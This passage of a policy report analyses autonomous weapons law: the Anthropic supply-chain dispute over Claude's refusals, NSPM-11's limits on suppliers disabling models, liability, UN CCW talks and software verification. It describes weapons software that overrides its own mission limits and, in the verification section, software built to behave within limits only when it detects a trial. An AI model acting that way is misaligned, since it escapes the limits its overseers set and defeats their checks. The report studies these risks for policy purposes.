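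Anthropic challenged this in two courts, which reached different results under different statutes, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. One statute defines a supply-chain risk in terms of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, held on 27 August that this statute did not cover a company's good-faith enforcement of limits in its contract, and set aside the designation made under it. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she described the government's record as "slim".

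The other statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority held that training Claude to refuse tasks was a form of manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a copy of an ABC News report.

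That is the latest ruling, but Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the court will probably agree to rehear it. The prediction is based on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive, which is little evidence for a forecast.

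Both rulings concern procurement. Anthropic could refuse to sell its model for a particular use, and the dispute was about what the government could do in response. Neither court had to decide whether a supplier may refuse such a sale.

### The case for and against a supplier's limits

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues the government's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He objects that operations become uncertain when a supplier keeps control over the lawful military uses of a mission-critical system. That control can also be criticised on democratic grounds, because voters can remove a government that fights badly but not a company's directors.

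On the other side, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A supplier may know more than its customer about how its model fails. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that no company can promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

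Like a rule-checker's veto, a supplier's restriction can stop an attack but cannot authorise one. A company that declines to sell its model for autonomous weapons does not take over anyone's engagement authority, and the Pentagon can buy another model or build its own. The Pentagon has a much stronger complaint if the supplier can interfere after commanders have come to rely on the system. A model that stops working halfway through an operation could leave troops without cover, without anyone in the chain of command having chosen that.

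NSPM-11 addresses this second situation by requiring agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* notes that a company could not withdraw a deployed model even over safety concerns. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

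The ban on unapproved changes makes sense for safety as well as for control, because a supplier's update could otherwise put untested software into a drone that a commander has already permitted to attack.

The ban on disabling a system is harder to judge. Suppose a supplier discovers that its model mistakes some ambulances for military lorries. Under the memorandum, the supplier cannot switch the model off, so it has to warn the Pentagon and wait. That rightly leaves the decision with people who can weigh the danger to civilians against the danger to troops. But the memorandum sets no deadline for a response, and the drones will keep flying with a known fault until someone acts. A contract could require the supplier to report such faults at once and name an officer with authority to ground the drones.

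The memorandum is also unclear about refusals that a supplier builds in and discloses before the sale. These refusals prevent some uses, but the government knew about them when it signed the contract.

### Britain and China

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy paper from Britain's Ministry of Defence, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Real-time supervision can satisfy this, and so can limits that people set beforehand on the system's operation. The British phrase is therefore about as flexible as the American one. The government has declined to officially define an autonomous weapon, which makes it harder to tell what the policy covers. The ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, requires defence organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for their use of AI. This gives outsiders someone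 to question, but the appointment does not give the officer authority to attack.

In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China listed five basic characteristics of the weapons it wanted to discuss: they are lethal, operate without human control for the whole task, cannot be stopped once started, have indiscriminate effects, and can learn and expand their abilities beyond human expectations. In a 2022 paper for the talks, it called systems with these features "unacceptable" and described "acceptable" weapons as those that stay under human control, that people can suspend at any time, and that comply with humanitarian law.

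The fifth characteristic is similar to the French committee's worry about systems that rewrite their own limits. But a weapon appears to fall into the unacceptable category only if it has all of the characteristics, which leaves a wide range of weapons between the two categories.

The table applies the three policies to two weapons. The entries are interpretations of the published texts, not decisions by the governments.

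| | A munition that searches a fixed area for radars and cannot be recalled | A drone that keeps learning and changes what it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Possible after senior review | Not expressly banned, but hard to reconcile with the duty to test changes |
| Britain | Possible if the preset limits are enough for the context | Probably unacceptable, since people's limits no longer determine its targets |
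| China | Neither clearly acceptable nor clearly unacceptable | Unacceptable only if it also has the other four features |

The American policy is the most detailed of the three because it names the officials who must approve the weapon. China appears to have published nothing comparable about its own approval process. Its diplomatic paper condemns a narrow class of weapons but does not show who in its forces could stop one from entering service.

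### Who answers when a weapon exceeds its permission

A commander permits a drone to attack military lorries on one road until 15:00. At 15:10, it destroys a bus. The legal consequences differ for the state, the commander, the operator and the developer.

**The state** is the easiest to hold responsible. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's armed forces counts as the state's own even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. A government therefore cannot avoid responsibility by pointing out that the drone's permission had expired. Someone still has to show that the attack broke an international obligation, and the state may argue that it was an honest and reasonable mistake. States also sometimes pay without accepting legal liability, as the United States did when it agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the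 families of those killed on the Iranian airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down.

**The commander** can be responsible in two ways. One is directly, for the decision to launch. The other is command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for crimes that they fail to prevent or punish. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable if three conditions hold:

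1. The forces that committed the crime were under the commander's effective command and control.
2. The commander knew about the crime, or should have known in the circumstances.
3. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or punish it, or to refer it for prosecution.

Command responsibility is easier to apply to human subordinates than to drones, because it requires a crime by a subordinate and a drone, having no intentions, cannot commit one. A commander may be liable if an operator deliberately sends a drone against a bus. If software alone caused the attack, prosecutors would have to rely on the commander's own decision to launch. In the case of the drones hunting for a scattered tank formation, Just Security finds it unclear whether or how the doctrine would apply to the officer who approved the original target.

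The three conditions are still a useful guide to what a commander ought to do. A commander who has read that the same model kept operating past its end time last week *should know* that it may do so again, and can prevent this by grounding the drones until engineers fix the fault. Britain has joined the court, but the United States and China have not. Military law in most countries also punishes neglect of duty, even without a war crime.

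**The operator** answers for entering the wrong time, ignoring a clear warning or carrying out a plainly unlawful order. It is unfair to blame an operator who had four seconds to stop the drone while watching a dozen others. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame for a system they had little control over.

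**The developer** usually works far from the battlefield and long before the attack, so a war-crimes case against it would be difficult without proof that it knowingly helped. Lawsuits are also difficult. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims about design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about but the government did not.

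The last condition bears on the dispute over suppliers. If a company warns that its model is too unreliable for autonomous weapons and the government uses it in one anyway, the warning helps protect the company and makes it harder for officials to call a resulting failure unforeseeable.

The table shows how the answer for the bus changes with the cause. In every row, the state may also have to answer.

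| Why the drone attacked at 15:10 | Who is most clearly at fault |
|---|---|
| The operator entered 16:00 as the end time | The operator, and perhaps a commander who had nobody check it |
| The commander knew of the same fault and launched anyway | The commander |
| The supplier knew that an update had disabled the timer and told nobody | The supplier |
| Officials skipped a test that would have revealed the fault | Those officials |
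| No reasonable test would have revealed the fault | Possibly nobody |

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The last row is the basis of a well-known argument against autonomous weapons. In *The Responsibility Gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) observed that people usually answer for a machine because they can control or predict it, and that they are less able to do so when the machine learns. Robert Sparrow (2007) applied the point to weapons in *Killer Robots*. He argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He concluded that using an autonomous weapon would be unethical, because the programmer could not foresee its choices, the commander could not control it, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.

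The obvious reply to Sparrow is that a commander who activates a weapon without being able to predict its behaviour is at fault for doing so. If someone releases a dangerous dog in a playground, nobody excuses them because the dog chose which child to bite. The reply fits the ICRC's position that a user who cannot predict a weapon's effects is firing blind. It also reverses Sparrow's argument, because the more unpredictable the weapon is, the clearer the fault in using it.

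The reply works well for the weapons that Sparrow found most troubling, but it does not fully close the gap. One difficulty is that a commander can be at fault without committing a crime. The Rome Statute generally requires a person to intend a result or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A commander who knowingly takes an 8% risk of a wrong attack expects the launch to go well, and so may not meet that standard. The Yugoslavia tribunal applied a looser one in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, accepting recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. But under the Rome Statute's stricter standard, careless activation may lead only to dismissal or a charge of neglecting a duty.

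The risk also looks different from higher up the chain. In the earlier example of a munition searching for radars, each launch had about a 7.7% chance of a wrong attack. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack in 100 launches is

1 − 0.923¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9997

A general who approves all 100 launches can be almost certain that one will go wrong, even though no battery commander can say that a particular launch will. This does not make the general a criminal, since a campaign with ordinary bombs also produces mistakes that staff can predict on average, and the law accepts some of them. But the person who can foresee the harm most confidently is some distance from the person who launches the weapon. An inquiry that covers only the operator and the battery will therefore miss the most important decision, which was the general's approval.

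Several people may each make a small, defensible choice, and the combined risk may still be unreasonable. For example, a tester accepts a 2% error rate, a drafter widens the box slightly, and a commander relies on both. Armies faced this problem before they had autonomous weapons, as the inquiry into the British Tornado showed when it blamed a combination of failures. The best remedy may be to make one named person responsible for the combined risk before launch, since the directive's reviewers approve a weapon and do not see each mission.

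Nobody is to blame for the remaining kind of failure, which no reasonable person could have foreseen. The same is true when a well-made bomb with a hidden defect falls on a house. Sparrow's argument would also count against that bomb, unless harm that results from a machine's selection of a target is special, as he thought it was. For the victims' families, it may matter more whether the state explains what happened and compensates them, which it can do without finding a culprit.

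This excuse should also become harder to use over time. The first time a drone ignores its end time after a restart, the failure may be a surprise. If the forces record it and share the report, the next commander should know about the danger. An incident repository like the one in the Senate draft would therefore help engineers and also reduce the number of failures that commanders could truthfully call unforeseeable, provided that commanders have access to it and a duty to read it.

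## What international rules are being proposed?

A government can rewrite or waive its own rules on autonomous weapons, and those rules do not bind its enemies. States have discussed common rules since 2014, mainly under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which includes the 1996 mine protocol. In November 2026 the CCW's parties agreed to spend two more years developing an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, but they did not agree on whether it will be legally binding.

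### A forum in which one state can block the rest

The Convention is a framework, and its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and others. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. But the 128 parties decide by consensus, so one state can stop the others from adopting a protocol that it could have declined to join. It may do so because allies that joined might refuse to fight alongside forces using a banned weapon.

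Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots jointly accused some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule. But the rule also helps keep the main military powers in the talks. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either of the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which states negotiated outside the Convention.

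States may have a partial way around the need for consensus. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Panama suggested that they look at Article 8 of the Convention, according to an unofficial machine transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Under that article, a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol, so one state could not prevent the negotiations. The conference would still have to adopt the protocol by consensus, as states did with the Convention.

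Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the talks began as informal meetings between 2014 and 2016, and that the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. The group met for a total of 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature".

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September, but the official date is 4 September because the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had proposed stopping the clock. The report's elements are not binding. The *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft by the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems), gives the proposed rules in detail. Later statements by the chair and delegations show that the final text is weaker than this draft in several places, but these statements do not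 cover every clause.

The draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. A drone that does this counts even if a person set its target profile. Since the components need not be in one vehicle, the description could also cover headquarters software that picks targets for munitions.

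According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record hours before adoption that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its designed purpose. The US directive, by contrast, relies partly on what a weapon's makers intend. On the chair's reading, a drone with a dormant mode for choosing its own targets counts as autonomous, whatever its maker calls it, but a weapon that attacks only a group its users chose, such as a particular formation, apparently does not.

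The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase about as flexible as the British and American ones. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) confirms that the final text still treats control and judgement as necessary for complying with the law. Neither version requires an operator to approve each attack. Italy said that people may exercise control and judgement "directly or indirectly", and Türkiye put on record that it sees no requirement for constant direct control.

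Human Rights Watch also lists what Russia, the United States and others had removed or narrowed by the end. They removed references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They also removed references to design and development, although a designer may install a mode that no commander knows about.

The chair had already dropped a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had.

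The December draft's limits on an attack are nearly the same as those in a good permission. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a system can carry out by itself, and confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects. The draft contains no figures, so it could allow a week-long search of a province if the commander could adequately anticipate and control the effects. Italy says the final text has concrete measures for applying judgement and control, but Panama complains that it lacks guidance on how to apply them in practice, so some of the detail in the December list may have been lost.

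### Lost links and self-authorisation

The December draft has no rule for a weapon that loses contact with its operator, and the chair's summary of the final elements does not mention one. Under the nearest provision, states should ensure that people can deactivate a system in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy or disable itself. Because of the "or", a drone with a radio abort command and no timer to disable it would comply, even though nobody could stop it while its radio was jammed.

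The draft did address self-authorisation. States were to ensure that a system could not "significantly" modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. France draws a similar line in its own policy. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports concern about the word "significantly", which is understandable because even a small change can matter. If a drone extends its own end time from 15:00 to 15:10, a bus could arrive in those ten minutes. In September the chair replaced terms such as "substantially" with "material" throughout the text, but "material" is hardly more precise.

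The clause on mission parameters then seems to have disappeared. It was still in the text on the afternoon of 4 September, when Türkiye said it understood the clause not to preclude autonomous functions within parameters that a person had authorised earlier, "including for self-protection and navigation". The following week, France listed limits on a system changing its mission parameters among the missing elements. Austria said at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The transcripts do not show who removed the clause, and they were produced by speech-recognition software, so some details could be wrong.

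The rule on changes after fielding was also dropped. The December draft had called for a legal review of any modification that significantly affects how a system selects and attacks targets. France lists this rule as missing too, and the United States said the group had needed more time to agree on when and how states should review modifications.

The September elements therefore appear to contain no specific rule on either problem, though their general provisions may still apply. For example, users of a drone that rewrites its target list in ways nobody can foresee would struggle to meet any requirement that they understand its effects.

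### The November conference and who wanted what

The Convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Before it began, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. The proposal failed, and the parties instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews. The conference's Swiss president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop".

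Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair, because the group may now write an instrument instead of only listing elements for one, but any state that opposes a treaty can still prevent one in 2028.

**Russia** told the September meeting that it saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions or prohibitions. It said existing law applies in full, human control is important, and each state should decide what form that control takes. It also sees large advantages in the weapons. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the November talks and that Ukraine was among the states that supported or could accept a protocol.

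**The United States** was more positive about the talks. It praised the agreed description of the weapons and the paragraphs on control, and asked for a multi-year mandate with more sessions, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. But Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Washington prefers national guidelines to binding rules. The request for more time is reasonable on technical grounds, but it would also suit a government that wanted to delay a treaty.

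**Israel** also opposed the treaty proposal, according to Khaama Press, citing Reuters. In earlier rounds of talks, Israel had argued that existing law was adequate and that autonomous weapons could have humanitarian benefits.

China supported developing rules within the Convention and asked for a mandate acceptable to all. India wanted the expert group to continue its discussions and warned against stigmatising new technology. Türkiye insisted that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

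**The states seeking a treaty** argued that more discussion would not resolve the remaining issues. Austria wanted negotiations to draw a line "between the acceptable and the unacceptable". Switzerland also wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. Panama proposed that if the group received another mandate only for discussion, it should meet for no more than five days.

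The size of this camp depends on what is counted. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the Convention, a majority of its members. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. According to the ICRC, the resolution called for states to negotiate an instrument. In November, about 100 countries supported binding rules. Stop Killer Robots reports that 156 states supported a resolution in 2025.

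The highest figure is the weakest evidence of support for a treaty, because a General Assembly resolution on such matters is a recommendation and an "instrument" may be a political declaration. Still, the Assembly votes by majority, so it could start negotiations that the Convention's consensus rule prevents. South Africa wants a treaty but argues against leaving the Convention because separate forums could deepen divisions between states. Russia calls other forums counterproductive.

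### The ICRC's two prohibitions

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for a treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants restrictions on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use them. It also wants humans to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene in time. The working paper announced by ICRC (2026) repeats the proposed ban on targeting people and the limit to objects that are military by nature. It also asked for a mandate to negotiate in 2027.

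The table shows how these proposals, and the clause missing from the September elements, would apply to three drones that widen their own target lists. The entries are interpretations.

| What the drone does | Ban on unpredictable weapons | Ban on targeting people | Limit to objects military by nature | December clause on mission parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps learning and starts attacking other vehicles | Covers it | Does not cover it | Covers it if the new targets include civilian vehicles | Covers it if the change is significant |
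| Adds tanks to a list of radars when its link fails, as its manual describes | Probably does not cover it | Does not cover it | Does not cover it | Covers it unless a person approved the switch |
| Starts attacking soldiers near the lorries on its list | Covers it if nobody could have predicted this | Unclear | Covers it | Covers it |

It is unclear whether the ban on targeting people applies in the last case, because nobody designed the drone to attack soldiers or sent it to do so. The treaty could cover such cases by extending the ban to weapons that are *capable of* selecting people as targets. The chair's reading of the September text applies the same test to autonomy in general. Extending the ban this way would probably prohibit many more weapons, since software that can recognise a lorry can often be retrained to recognise a person.

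The second drone is the hardest case for these proposals because it behaves predictably and attacks only military equipment, so neither prohibition applies and it complies with the limit on targets. The ICRC's requirement for supervision might cover it, but a drafter would have to specify that when the link fails, either supervision must continue or the weapon must stop. To deal with self-authorisation, a treaty would need both rules like the ICRC's, which mainly concern what a weapon may attack and whether people can foresee the result, and a rule like the December clause on who may change the permission.

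### Is existing law enough?

No state in these talks claims that autonomous weapons are outside the law. Those that oppose a treaty argue that IHL already forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, whatever weapon is used. General rules also last longer than technical ones, since a treaty clause about one method of machine learning could be out of date before enough states had joined for it to take effect.

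Existing law may also demand more than its critics suppose. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) examines what this duty requires when a machine selects the target. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) calls the capacity to select targets the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon. The duty already rules out much of what a treaty would restrict if it requires a person to check each target, but far less if a well-tested sensor can do the checking.

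That uncertainty is an argument for specific rules. The United States prefers to rely on existing law, but it told the September meeting that states still needed to spell out how that law applies to these weapons. Austria fears a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". States also have different legal obligations. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it declined to accept the September elements as a statement of customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they have joined.

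The gap is wider on self-authorisation, because an attack can exceed its permission and still be lawful. If a drone has permission to attack until 15:00 and destroys an enemy lorry at 15:10, with no civilians nearby, the attack may not have broken any rule of IHL.

A rule against self-modification would oblige the state to fix this fault before it harmed anyone the law protects. A government could reply that its own rules of engagement deal with the fault and that the law has no reason to intervene until such harm occurs. That is a reasonable answer for one lorry, but the same fault could kill the passengers of a bus the next day.

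In 1995, states adopted the Convention's protocol banning blinding lasers before any army had used them widely, even though the general ban on unnecessary suffering arguably covered them already. This shows that the forum can agree on a specific rule early. Enforcing a rule on autonomous weapons would probably be harder, because an inspector can examine a laser built to blind, whereas a drone can look the same before and after an update that lets it choose its own targets.

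### Could anyone verify a limit set in software?

The Convention has no inspectors, and Türkiye has already stated that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code or training data. A treaty could still use digital fingerprints, which reveal that software has changed without revealing what is in it:

1. A state gives inspectors a fingerprint of the approved software, which is a short code calculated from the whole program.
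2. Inspectors pick drones from storage and calculate the fingerprint of the software in each.
3. If even one character of the program has changed, the codes will almost certainly differ.

Suppose a state has 10,000 drones and has secretly altered 100 of them. If inspectors check 50 at random, their chance of finding at least one altered drone is about

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

and they would have to check about 300 to raise it to 95%. Even a perfect result would apply only to that day. A state could load different software once the inspectors had left, which might take a few hours for the whole fleet. Building forbidden missiles takes far longer and is much easier to notice.

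A matching fingerprint also does not show that the approved software stays within its limits. Inspectors would have to watch trials to check this, and a state could design software that stays within its limits only when it detects a trial.

A ban on self-modification may be one of the easier software rules to check, because a program that a drone has rewritten no longer matches its original digital fingerprint. Unauthorised changes to the target list, area and end time are harder to detect, since commanders legitimately change these for each mission. Engineers could store these settings in a separate file with the commander's digital signature, which would no longer match if the drone changed the file in flight. But an attack drone usually destroys its memory, and the only other copy of the file would belong to the state under suspicion. The loss of "traceability" from the September elements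 therefore matters, because the word could have supported a duty to keep such records.

Some limits don't depend on software. Inspectors can count warheads, measure fuel and check whether a drone has an antenna or a separate battery that disables its fuse. Investigators can also examine wreckage, as Ukrainian experts did in Zaporizhzhia.

A treaty can still be useful if compliance is hard to verify, but it can achieve less. Most of international humanitarian law has no advance inspections either, and armies still train their soldiers to follow it. But a government that expects its enemy to switch off its weapons' limits on the first day of a war will want to be able to do the same. A treaty is therefore more likely to influence the way careful states design and use their weapons than to reassure them about their rivals.

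### Nuclear launch decisions

Several nuclear powers have made political commitments about nuclear weapons, the most extreme case. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly stated that they would keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea joined neither statement.

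The three allies' statement covers both the decision and the information a leader relies on to make it, but the statement by Biden and Xi mentions only the decision. Under the narrower wording, software could detect an apparent attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, and a president with a few minutes to decide could do little except accept or reject its account. A person would still make the decision, but might base it on a machine's mistake.

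Neither statement defines human control, provides for inspections or binds a later government. They also don't cover conventional attacks on nuclear forces. If an autonomous drone added an early-warning radar to its own target list and attacked it, the other side might think a nuclear strike was coming, even though people still controlled every nuclear weapon.

Wider support has been hard to secure. The United States included a similar pledge in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, but left it out of the version that other countries endorsed that November.
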